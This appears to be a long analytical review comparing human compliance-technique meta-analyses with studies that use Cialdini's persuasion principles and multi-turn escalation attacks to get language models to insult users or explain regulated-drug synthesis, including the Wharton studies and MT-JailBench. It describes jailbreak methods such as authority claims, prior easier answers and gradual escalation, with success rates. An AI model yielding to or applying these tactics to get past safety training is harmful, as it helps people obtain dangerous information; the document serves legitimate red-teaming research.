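Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and found compliance rates similar to the originals. They approached 410 people, compared with 72 in the original, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, Genschow's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. This is much better evidence than foot-in-the-door has from its direct replication.

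Pooled estimates of the door-in-the-face effect, in which people who have just refused a large request are more likely to agree to a smaller one, are modest. Dillard and colleagues calculated an r of 0.15. O'Keefe and Hale's 2001 meta-analysis found an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise compliance from the original study's baseline of 16.7% to about 23%, compared with the 50% that study reported. The most recent synthesis, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), reports a weighted r of 0.14 for verbal compliance over 89 comparisons and 0.08 for behaviour over 53. The technique therefore has less effect on whether people do what was asked than on whether they agree to it.

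Cialdini's explanation is reciprocal concession, in which the other person feels obliged to give some ground because the requester has backed down. This explains why the technique loses its effect when a different person makes the smaller request, since that person hasn't conceded anything. It is less good at explaining why the effect fades so quickly, since people return favours that are years old. In another experiment from 1975, Arnie Cann and colleagues asked people to hand out 15 road-safety brochures. With no earlier request, 62% agreed. Nearly 90% agreed when asked immediately after refusing to spend two hours counting cars, but only half did when the second request came 7 to 10 days later.

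O'Keefe and Marianne Figge proposed instead that people feel guilty about refusing to help a good cause, and agree to a smaller favour to feel better. Guilt wears off, which fits the effect of delay, and people feel little guilt about refusing to buy a product, which fits the finding that the technique works best for charities. But if guilt were the cause, people who refused the first request should also be more willing to help someone else, and Dolinski points out that they aren't.

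*Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, 2011) describes the most informative experiment on this question, which varied one sentence. A charity volunteer approached 168 women at a French university. In three of the four groups, the volunteer first asked for help every weekend for at least a year and, when the women refused, asked for a single Saturday instead. The volunteer asked the fourth group only for the Saturday.

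| What the volunteer did | Agreed to one Saturday |
|---|---|
| Asked only for the Saturday | 28.6% |
| Asked for the year first | 52.4% |
| Asked for the year first, adding that some people understandably can't accept | 31.0% |
| Asked for the year first, adding that it was hard to understand why some people don't accept | 73.8% |

The concession was identical in the last three rows, but the lift ranged from 2 to 45 points, so the concession can't be the whole explanation. Terrier and colleagues conclude that refusing creates tension, which could come from guilt or from worry about what the volunteer thinks. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each group had 42 women. Genschow and colleagues interpret their replication as support for reciprocity, because people complied more after refusing a large request than after hearing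 a similarly small one. But guilt could also explain that difference, since refusing a large charitable request could make people feel guiltier.

In Dillard and colleagues' analysis, the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques worked only for prosocial causes. That is probably too strict, since experimenters have used door-in-the-face to sell home-made cheese. The 2025 review found larger effects on verbal compliance among students and when fewer people in the control group agreed. It found larger effects on behaviour when people were asked for money than when they were asked to volunteer.

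The evidence that an opening request can also be too large is weak. Mark Pendleton and Daniel Batson argued that nobody looks bad for refusing something outrageous, so a moderately large request should work better. Their data supported this, but a later team couldn't reproduce the result. Matthew Abrahams and Robert Bell opened by asking for either 30 hours or 10 hours of work for people with AIDS, and the difference had no effect. Some meta-analyses have found that the size of the concession doesn't matter, though later work suggests it does.

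The effect reverses more clearly when the request itself is wrong. Magdalena Paska asked drivers in a Polish supermarket car park to sign a petition to abolish parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. When she first asked drivers to collect signatures, all of them refused, and only 12.5% then signed. In a second experiment, a third of students signed a petition against public support for homeless people when she asked directly, but none did after refusing to join a protest. Refusing to help a bad cause gives people little to feel guilty about, and may make them notice what they are being asked to support. These are only two experiments, but tests of language models often use requests that a model ought to refuse, which are more like the parking petition than a zoo trip.

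### Low-balling and a few added words

In low-balling, the requester gets someone to agree to a request and then makes the terms less favourable. For example, a car salesman might agree on a price and then claim it has to be $500 higher. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published studies with 1,749 participants and found 53.7% compliance with the technique and 32.6% without it, which gives an r of 0.21 and an odds ratio of 2.41. These figures pool participants across all the studies, which can distort the result when the studies have different baselines. Comparing each low-ball group only with its own control group gives an odds ratio of about 2.8, so pooling doesn't seem to have inflated the effect.

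The increase in cost has to be small. In one study, 26.3% of people gave $2 to the American Cancer Society when researchers asked for it outright. When researchers asked for $1.50 and then raised the total to $2, 40.5% gave the full amount. That fell to 18.9% when they started at $1 and 10.8% when they started at 50 cents. In the five studies where the cost rose by at least half, average compliance was lower with the technique than without it (27.6% against 35.5%), though the difference could be due to chance. Burger and Caputo suggest that a large increase provokes reactance or looks unreasonable beside the original cost. They also describe two experiments in which the effect shrank or disappeared when someone else announced the higher cost, which suggests that people feel committed to the person as well as to the action.

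In the "that's not all" technique, the seller names a price and then lowers it or adds something before the customer can answer. In *The "that's-not-all" compliance-gaining technique*, Lee, Moon and Feeley (2019) pooled 18 comparisons, far fewer than are available for door-in-the-face, to find out when the technique works.

The "but you are free" technique consists of telling people that they can accept or refuse a request. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, preregistered a meta-analysis of 52 experiments with 19,528 participants. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (r of about 0.21), and effects were stronger face to face. They judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and the average effect in those was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. Most of the evidence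 that the technique works therefore comes from studies with a higher risk of bias, though the interval is too wide to show that it doesn't work.

Two other techniques apply mostly to donations. *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique* (2017) found that telling people "even a penny helps" made them more likely to give (r = 0.22 over 34 comparisons), but they gave smaller amounts and the total raised was about the same. The pique technique, asking for an odd amount, is supposed to stop people from refusing automatically. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* (2017) found an r of 0.27 over 17 comparisons, the largest of any of these requesting techniques. But Feeley, Dietrich and Musone ran three studies of it in *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining* (2014), including requests for $3.17 instead of $3.00, and found no significant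 difference in compliance or in the average gift.

### Why the famous experiments exceed the averages

For three of the techniques, it's possible to calculate r for a well-known early experiment and compare it with the pooled figure.

| Technique | Early experiment | r in that experiment | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Billboard, after a small safe-driving sign (1966) | 0.59 | 0.17 |
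| Door-in-the-face | Zoo trip (1975) | 0.35 | 0.14 for verbal compliance |
| Low-balling | Cialdini's first low-ball study (1978) | 0.29 | 0.21 |

(The calculation for the zoo trip assumes that Cialdini divided his 72 students equally among the three groups.)

Small samples account for much of the gap. Suppose that a technique raises compliance from 30% to 45%, and that many researchers test it with 24 people in each group. With groups this small, a difference must reach about 27 percentage points to be significant on the usual test. Fewer than one in five of these experiments would reach that threshold, and all those that did would overstate the true effect of 15 points. If journals favor significant results and textbooks favor striking ones, most of the experiments that become famous will overestimate the effect, even if everyone involved is honest. The billboard figure is also high because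 it comes from the most successful of four versions. The other three give an r of about 0.33.

The same arithmetic makes failed replications hard to interpret. An experiment needs about 270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.17, and about 1,200 to detect one of 0.08. Unless their samples were large, the null results from Poland and Ukraine in 2013 therefore don't show that foot-in-the-door has stopped working.

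The Cologne replication had more than five times as many people as the original zoo experiment and still found similar rates, so chance alone doesn't explain the original result. A meta-analysis combines similar procedures with weaker versions, such as those with a long delay or a commercial request. The pooled r of 0.14 is therefore a fair guess for an untested version of door-in-the-face, but it probably underestimates the effect of the original version.

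Even pooled estimates can be too high if studies with significant results were more likely to be published. Fillon and colleagues estimated that 6% of all experiments ever run on "but you are free", including unpublished ones, should have given a significant result (the expected discovery rate), compared with 5% by chance alone.

Some of the underlying data may also be unreliable. Nicolas Guéguen, who ran many field experiments on compliance, has had papers retracted, including studies of touch, eye contact and hair colour (Retraction Watch, *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted*, 2025). A retraction notice cites implausible methods and a lack of ethics approval. The publisher Taylor & Francis has also attached expressions of concern to four of his articles in the journal *Social Influence* (Retraction Watch, *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions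 of concern*, 2024). Guéguen contributed three of the 19 low-ball studies, though nothing indicates that those three are among the retracted papers. Excluding them lowers the odds ratio only slightly, from 2.41 to 2.31, with compliance at 55.3% with the technique and 34.9% without it.

### Guilt and reciprocity in donation conversations

Experiments usually test one tactic at a time, whereas real persuaders mix several. In the online conversations that Petrova and colleagues labelled, the persuader used 4.4 of the 41 strategies on average, and 53.6% of the conversations ended in a donation. In a statistical model, the broad categories of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in who donated. Adding how positive and interested the other person sounded raised this to 8.2%.

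Individual strategies did slightly better. People donated more often in conversations with reciprocity (a correlation of about 0.10) and less often in those with guilt (about −0.14). These correlations are similar in size to the effects of the sequential techniques. The guilt result was similar with each of the three language models that labelled the conversations. People also donated more often when the persuader appealed to commitment and consistency (63.5% against 51.2%), but in the model of broad categories this association disappeared once Petrova and colleagues accounted for the other person's sentiment and interest. The associations for guilt and reciprocity remained after a similar adjustment, with odds ratios of 0.60 and 2.41.

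Adjusting for the other person's tone could remove part of a strategy's effect. The tone may have led the persuader to choose the strategy, but the strategy may also have caused the tone. Replies to guilt appeals were much cooler than average, which is consistent with both explanations. Only an experiment that assigned strategies at random could separate them.

Experiments on guilt found the opposite. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) pooled 47 effects and found that guilt increased compliance, with a correlation of 0.26, or 0.35 after corrections for measurement error and restricted range. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the meta-analysis concerns guilt that people experience, while Petrova and colleagues coded messages that seemed designed to induce it. Someone told that children are dying may feel lectured rather than guilty. O'Keefe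 drew this distinction between a message's features and its effects, and here it may explain why the results have opposite signs. For a test on language models, the closer human comparison is the effect of guilt messages, for which the evidence is weaker.

### Tactics without a pooled estimate

Marwell and Schmitt's list includes promises, threats, claims of expertise, reminders of a debt, and assurances that a good person would say yes. None of the meta-analyses above estimates how much these tactics increase real compliance. Guilt is close to their "negative self-feeling" and "moral appeal" but not the same as either. Researchers may have pooled experiments on some of these tactics under other names.

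The same meta-analyses also cover only some of Cialdini's principles. Foot-in-the-door and low-balling bear on commitment, and door-in-the-face may bear on reciprocity, if concession rather than guilt explains it. There are no estimates for authority, social proof, liking, scarcity or unity. The r of 0.14 for door-in-the-face measures the effect of making a smaller request after someone refuses a large one, so it doesn't predict the effect of bringing a gift.

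## Do the seven principles of influence raise a model's compliance?

The meta-analyses of human studies leave out most of Cialdini's seven principles, but a team led from the Wharton School, with Cialdini as a co-author, has tested all seven on language models. In both of the team's studies, models complied more often with prompts that used a principle than with matched controls. However, the size of the increase depends heavily on the wording, and in the newer study several tactics did worse than simply asking.

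### The preliminary study

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, made two requests of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One was to call the user a jerk, and the other was to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle they wrote a prompt that used it and a control that left it out or neutralised it. In the authority prompts, for example, the user claimed that somebody had promised the model would help. That person was a famous AI developer in one version and a man who knew nothing about AI in the other. They ran each of the 28 combinations 1,000 times, and GPT-4o mini also served as the judge of whether each reply complied. Compliance was 33.4% with the controls and 72.1% with the principles. (The preprint gives 33.3% and 72.0%.)

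| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, with tactic | Drug, control | Drug, with tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
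| All seven | 28.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 76.5% |

Every control for the drug request asked for the same information, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for the liking control, in which the user remarked that humans are impressive compared with other animals and then asked for a favour. That preamble raised compliance by 99 points, about as much as the most effective tactic did, which left almost no room for flattery to raise it further.

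Meincke and colleagues then tried five more requests (three insults and two drugs) in 70,000 conversations. The increase in compliance fell from 39 points to 28. Commitment was again the most reliable principle, but the order of the other six wasn't consistent.

### The 2026 study

The follow-up appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes it as preregistered. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are among their developers' smaller and cheaper models. All three had reasoning switched on, so they deliberated in writing before answering.

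This time every request was for help making a regulated substance. Meincke and colleagues started from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of regulated chemicals, and sorted the candidates by pharmacological category. They piloted every candidate to see how often the models complied without any tactic. Then they drew one substance from each of six categories, excluding any that the models always refused or always helped with.

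The team kept only the middling requests because a tactic can't raise compliance that is already at 100%, and a modest push may have no visible effect on a request that a model never grants. They had run into both problems in a 2025 pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini. Of 49 combinations of request and principle, 12 had full compliance in the control condition and 10 had none in either condition. In the other 27, the principles raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Counting the 22 excluded combinations as having no increase lowers the average increase from about 10 percentage points to about 6. Choosing borderline requests is a sensible way to detect an effect, but the resulting average applies to those requests and doesn't predict how a tactic would affect a request that a model reliably refuses.

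The team tested three models with six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt, which made 252 cells. It ran 500 conversations in each cell, or 126,000 in all. Because newer models often answer only in part, a judge model scored replies on three levels: a refusal, a partial answer that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities, and a full answer. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a PsyPost news report, describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that they include partial answers.

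Human raters checked the judge on a random sample, and their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.73. According to Dolan, the sample was 70 conversations, which puts the true correlation between about 0.60 and 0.82. That is respectable, but a judge that consistently scored too high could still correlate well with the raters, and 70 conversations are too few to show whether its errors were the same with and without the tactics.

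Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table's last column compares each tactic with the bare question instead of with its own control.

| Principle | Control | With tactic | Lift (points) | Difference from the bare question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | −12 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | +36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | −21 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | −16 |
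| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | +16 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | +29 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | −2 |

The lift was positive for every principle on every model, and statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations. Commitment had a lift of 36 points, and leaving it out lowers the average lift from 16 points to 12.

The control rates range from 19% to 57%, so the compliance rates with the tactics can't be compared across principles. Models complied with 76% of the social proof prompts and 45% of the unity prompts, but unity raised compliance more over its control. Models also complied more often with the social proof control, which was supposed to contain no tactic, than with the prompts that used authority, liking, reciprocity or unity.

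### Compared with simply asking

In the published example, the control for commitment is the question alone, sent as the first message without any persuasion tactic. These requests went to the same models and covered the same substances as the rest of the table, and 47% succeeded. Authority, liking and reciprocity had clearly lower success rates, and unity did no better than the control. The six tactics other than commitment averaged 46%.

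This doesn't contradict the lifts, because they are measured against matched controls, not against the question without a scene. The unity prompts cast the model as a chemistry student whom a woman approaches with the question. Compliance is 23% when she is a stranger and 45% when she is the student's sister, but the scene with the stranger gets 24 points less compliance than the question without a scene. Perhaps an elaborate story around a drug question looks like a jailbreak attempt, but the published averages can't confirm that.

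The matched control is the right comparison for studying whether family ties affect a model, but the right one for misuse is the bare question, since a malicious user can always leave out the story. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the tactics improve a malicious user's odds, but in their figures only commitment, social proof and scarcity, as worded, beat the bare question. Part of the gain for social proof and scarcity came from the surrounding prompt, because their controls also beat the bare question.

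In 2025, by contrast, every tactic had beaten the bare question on both requests.

### Whether each pair differs only in the tactic

Some of the 2026 pairs are closely matched. In the authority pair, a famous scientist and a stranger are nearby in both versions and only the person asking changes, so the model reads the famous name either way. But the asker's identity also affects the apparent risk, since an eminent scientist is more likely than a stranger to have a laboratory and a good reason. A person who answered the scientist and not the stranger might be deferring to authority or making a sensible guess about safety. The pair that replaces a stranger with a sister has the same problem. Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that for one substance this change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, and it's hard to know how much of the increase came from shared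 identity and how much from removing a suspicious stranger.

The control prompts for reciprocity and social proof already contain part of the tactic. In both reciprocity prompts, the user gives the model instructions for making a related substance. The prompts differ only in that the user photographed the instructions in the control and copied them out by hand in the active version. The 7-point lift is therefore the effect of a gift that took more work, and is weak evidence of how a gift compares with no gift. Both social proof prompts mention that university courses commonly discuss the synthesis, and the active version adds that students commonly look for different approaches. The lifts for both tactics may well understate the full tactic's effect. However, the clause about students also supplies an innocent reason for asking, which isn't social proof.

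The liking pair is fairly closely matched. The control mentions that the model has discussed such procedures before, and the active version praises how clearly the model explains them. The scarcity pair is also closely matched. Both versions format the request as data sent to a software service, and the active one includes a field implying that the system is about to restart. This is a reasonable test of time pressure, but it isn't really a tactic people use on one another.

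Commitment raises compliance the most, but its control is the least closely matched. The active version adds an easier chemistry question and the model's complete answer, so it differs from the control in length, number of turns and subject matter already under discussion. The earlier answer also gives the model an example of the kind of reply to write next. An extra exchange probably isn't enough to raise compliance, since *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that asking a harmless factual question first lowered it on all nine models tested, though the requests were quite different. The 36-point increase could still come from consistency, imitation of the earlier answer, or the way that answer makes the conversation look like a chemistry lesson.

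### What one wording per principle can show

The team wrote one pair of prompts for each principle and reused it for every model and substance. Running a prompt 500 times gives a precise estimate of how models respond to that prompt, but doesn't show how they would respond to another prompt based on the same principle.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on models, explains that repeated replies to one prompt aren't independent in the way that replies from different people are, and that treating them as if they were makes confidence intervals too narrow. Psychologists call a related error the fixed-effect fallacy, in which a researcher analyses the results as though the stimuli used were the only ones possible. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to researchers who judge a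 prompt by a single reply. The Wharton design doesn't rely on single replies, but it is open to the same objection about its prompts.

The 95% confidence interval for the overall increase in compliance depends heavily on what counts as the sample. It runs from about 15.5 to 16.5 percentage points if all 126,000 conversations are treated as independent, and from about 6 to 26 if the seven prompt pairs are the sample. The second calculation is crude, because the seven principles weren't chosen at random, but it is closer to the uncertainty that matters for the general claim that such principles raise compliance.

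All seven wordings raised compliance, which would happen only once in 128 times if each were as likely to lower it as to raise it. To show that tactics like these tend to help, though, the wordings would have to be a fair sample, and they probably aren't. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when newer models detect a tactic, and that they had to find subtler ways of applying pressure. Someone who picked the obvious wording for each principle might have found smaller increases, or even decreases.

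In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to abandon a correct factual answer for a false one, using twelve independently written versions of the pressure. The results depended substantially on which wording they used. In the small open model Qwen 3.5 4B, spreading the same cues over several turns, instead of presenting them together at the end, raised acceptance of the false answer by 27 points.

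For authority, even the direction can change. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), prefixes that invoked legal authority made three of four small models refuse questions about criminal matters more often. A prefix about a supreme court produced more refusals on average than one about a lawyer, the reverse of what deference would predict. On two of the models, these polite claims led to more refusals than an explicit attempt to override the safeguards. (The fourth model, Qwen 3, almost never refused anything.)

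Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles, because the effects varied so much with the wording. They gave a similar warning in their 2025 study, for which they had adjusted the prompts for each principle separately to avoid compliance rates near 0% or 100%. Neither study therefore shows that commitment generally works better than liking on language models.

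### Persuasive fingerprints

A second team, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), tested the same seven principles with entirely different wordings in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*. They had a model without safety training rewrite each of 520 harmful requests from a standard test set once per principle, then sent the results to six open models released between 2023 and early 2025. They report gains of 56% to 97%.

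Those percentages are the increase divided by the success rate with the rewritten prompts, not lifts, so a rise from 1% to 30% counts as a 97% gain. The comparison also favours the tactics, because a request counts as a success if any of its seven rewritten versions works, while the original is tried only once. The last column below shows the highest success rate that seven tries at the original could reach, 1 − (1 − p)⁷, where p is the success rate for one try. That maximum would be reached if every request had the same chance of success.

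| Model | Original request, one try | Any of seven rewritten versions | Most that seven tries at the original could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

Repeated tries could therefore in theory account for the whole increase for Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They can't for Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, so rewriting the requests had some effect on those models. That effect may not have come from the principles, because Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam had no matched control, such as requests rewritten in the same style without a principle. The closest comparison is a method from earlier work that rewrites requests as logical arguments, which isn't one of Cialdini's principles. It did better than the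 seven principles on four of the six models.

The "fingerprint" is each model's ranking of the principles by how much harmful information the replies contained. The prompts for every principle were based on the same 520 requests, so these rankings don't have the uneven baselines of the Wharton studies. The rankings differ a good deal between models. Authority ranked first for Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but last for Llama 3, and unity ranked first for DeepSeek-R1.

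The two teams agree that prompts written around the principles usually get more compliance than each team's chosen comparison, and that reciprocity is among the weakest principles. They disagree about scarcity, which had the strongest overall effect here but one of the smaller lifts in 2026, and about commitment, which had the largest lift at Wharton but came fifth or sixth of seven on every model here. The results for commitment may differ because the model had already granted an earlier request in the Wharton conversations, whereas a single rewritten message can only appeal to consistency. If so, the two teams tested different treatments under the name "commitment", and only the one with a real earlier answer is strong.

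### Why the effect was smaller in 2026

The increase in compliance fell from 39 points in the preliminary study to 16 in the main one. Meincke and colleagues suggest this is because the older model was smaller and didn't reason before answering, and because the insult was an easier request.

The insult request can't explain much of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results. In 2025 the principles raised compliance by 38 percentage points on the drug request and 39 on the insult. Baseline compliance with the drug request (38.5%) was also close to the 2026 baseline (35.3%). The drug was less tightly controlled than the 2026 substances, which may have mattered.

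The evidence that better models explain the drop is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4o came out in the same year as GPT-4o mini and doesn't use a separate reasoning step, yet the 2025 prompts raised its compliance by only about 10 points after the team had removed the combinations where compliance had no room to change. That's less than the 2026 average for three newer models that do reason. A large part of the 39-point increase may therefore have been specific to GPT-4o mini, so the drop doesn't have to reflect a trend across generations.

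The 2026 team also wrote new prompts, some with controls that already contained part of the tactic, and scored partial answers separately. Running the 2025 prompts on the newer models and the 2026 prompts on GPT-4o mini would help show which change mattered. The comments to Dolan suggest that simple tactics now provoke refusals. If so, the old prompts would probably have much smaller effects on the new models, and the 16 points partly reflect the skill of the people who rewrote the prompts. Resistance to crude persuasion may therefore have improved by more than the two headline figures imply.

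### The "parahuman" interpretation

Meincke and colleagues call these results "parahuman", meaning that the models act in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour. They don't claim that a model feels flattered or obliged. They tentatively attribute the results to training. In the training text, people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. A model trained to predict such text may learn that a compliment or a credential tends to come before agreement. Developers then train it further on human ratings, and raters tend to reward polite, cooperative replies, which could strengthen the same habits.

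This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Human writing is also full of people who see through flattery and refuse strangers, so the explanation could fit a negative result almost as easily as a positive one. Researchers could test its second half by comparing versions of the same model from before and after training on human ratings. The studies also had no human participants, and most of the principles lack pooled human figures, so the resemblance to people has so far been shown only in the direction of the effects.

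In the liking condition, one model wrote in its reasoning text, "The user is trying to butter me up." Meincke and colleagues compare this to people, who become harder to persuade once they notice a tactic. But the tactics still raised compliance with reasoning switched on, which the team takes as a sign that the susceptibility comes from patterns learned during training rather than from step-by-step reasoning. The study had no condition with reasoning switched off, so it didn't test this directly.

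Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that citing a supposed survey of people makes a model more likely to comply, while citing one of AIs has no effect. This would be surprising if it holds up, because people mostly follow others who resemble them, whereas the model would be following humans instead of other models. In their 2025 study, however, the social proof prompts cited other language models, and claiming that 92% of them had complied instead of 8% raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by 5 points for the insult and 17 for the drug. The newer models may behave differently, or the wording may again explain the discrepancy.

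Another possible explanation for human-like results in general is that the model recognises a famous experiment and reproduces its outcome. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people give an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else give it. Three open models almost never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time, but the two Llama models still didn't. In an unfamiliar version of the task, gpt-oss-120B conformed only 39% of the time when the experiment was named. Bose leaves open whether the model recognised the experiment or the name worked as a hint about what to do.

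Neither possibility explains the Wharton lifts very well, because the prompts there didn't name the principles, and models apparently complied less when they detected a tactic. Bose's results do challenge the idea that models have one general susceptibility to social pressure. A unanimous group had no effect on a question with a plain answer, while a vague remark about what students commonly do raised compliance with a drug request by 19 points. The difference may depend on how settled the answer was. When Bose tested anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, the number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers about facts it had learned, but the model followed it almost completely for invented quantities. The Wharton team had deliberately chosen requests that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused.

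## Does escalating over several turns work because of commitment?

In the 2026 Wharton study, compliance rose from 47% to 83% after the model had answered a single easier question. Studies of automated attacks that escalate over many turns have reported even higher rates. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, reported an average success rate of 83.9% on eight models from 2023. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, reported averages of 94% and 91% on two sets of harmful requests, across seven models. Both teams borrowed the idea from psychology and used it to explain their results. When Wang and colleagues asked their 60 harmful questions directly, they succeeded about 5% of the time. The difference of 79 points is far larger than the 31 points in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, an effect already well above the average in human studies (r = 0.17).

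But there are at least four reasons why a long conversation might succeed where a cold ask fails:

- Consistency: the model grants the request because it has already granted a smaller one.
- Context: the earlier turns supply information or an innocent setting, which would have had the same effect if the model had never agreed to anything.
- Attempts: every extra turn gives the attacker another chance.
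- Scoring: the judge counts replies that fall short of what the attacker originally wanted.

Of the four mechanisms, only consistency is what psychologists call commitment. All four can operate in the same conversation, so a study has to remove or equalise the other three to show that commitment has any effect.

### Five attacks under the same conditions

The best evidence on attempts and scoring comes from *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which ran five published multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. These included Weng and colleagues' foot-in-the-door attack and Crescendo, which both move gradually from harmless questions towards a harmful one. The study used each attack to try to elicit the same 159 harmful behaviours from four models, in conversations of at most five turns, with the same language model writing the attacker's messages.

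Zhang and colleagues varied each attack's budget and how success was judged. The larger budget roughly matched what the attack's inventors had used, with up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The smaller budget allowed 10 exchanges and no restarts after a failure. They scored the results first with the judge that came with each attack, and then with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

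| Target model | Foot-in-the-door: own judge, generous budget | Own judge, tight budget | Three judges, generous budget | Three judges, tight budget | Crescendo: three judges, tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 23.3% | 28.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% | 45.9% |

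The tight budget alone cost the foot-in-the-door attack at most 7.5 points. Requiring three judges to agree cost it between 59 and 69 points, and on GPT-4o about four in five of its apparent successes disappeared. (On Llama 3 70B it did slightly better with the tight budget under the three-judge rule, but with 159 behaviours a difference of that size could easily be chance.)

The controls also reversed the ranking of the two attacks. When the foot-in-the-door attack used its own judge and a large budget, it beat Crescendo by 86.8% to 74.2% on GPT-4o and by 71.1% to 24.1% on GPT-5. With both controls in place, Crescendo did better on all four models. Both attacks escalate gradually, so escalation alone can't explain how well either does.

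Other attacks depended much more on the budget. Two of them, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, lost between 16 and 36 points when Zhang and colleagues restricted their exchanges. So extra tries can matter, even though the budget had little effect on the foot-in-the-door attack.

### Why the judge matters so much

All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so the gap comes from how those instructions define success.

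The foot-in-the-door attack's own judge has two labels, safe and unsafe. A reply that contains a warning still counts as unsafe if it includes information that answers the request. Crescendo used a judge with a five-point scale, which distinguishes between general or theoretical information, related content, and replies that do everything the user asked. A gradual attack tends to produce many replies in the middle of that scale, because each message asks for only a little more than the last.

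Suppose an attack produces 20 complete answers, 65 partial answers and 15 refusals in 100 conversations. Its success rate is 85% if the judge counts partial answers and 20% if it doesn't. An attack that produced mostly complete answers or refusals would score about the same with either judge. That may be why Crescendo lost only 5 to 9 points under the three-judge rule. It was also first scored by the five-point judge, the strictest of the three, so its score had less room to fall.

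Partial answers may not be the whole explanation. Another of the three judges also uses only two labels, and its success rates were generally similar to those of the foot-in-the-door judge. But for the foot-in-the-door attack, it found less than half as many successes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may be overfitted to that attack's replies. Wang and colleagues' earlier 83.9% success rate has a similar weakness, because they counted answers with added warnings as successes.

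On the other hand, requiring three judges to agree may be too strict. The resulting success rate can't exceed the strictest judge's. If each judge recognised 90% of real successes and their errors were independent, all three would agree on only 73% of them. That would explain a modest drop, but not the loss of four successes in five. But a strict judge can miss far more than 10% of real successes. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges with human raters on replies from five models. A GPT judge agreed with the raters on only 13% of replies from a small DeepSeek model, and all of its errors were harmful replies that it had passed as safe. It agreed with them on 91% of replies from GPT-4.1 mini. Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe text, agreed with the raters on 77% of the DeepSeek replies but flagged 60% of the harmless ones.

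The three-judge figures may underestimate the foot-in-the-door attack for two further reasons. If an attack stops as soon as its own judge reports a success, a lenient judge may stop it at a partial answer when it could have gotten a complete one. Zhang and colleagues also limited conversations to five turns, whereas Weng and colleagues had planned twelve levels of escalation. The attack might do better under strict scoring with a strict judge of its own and more turns. Even so, its original success rates are poor evidence of full compliance.

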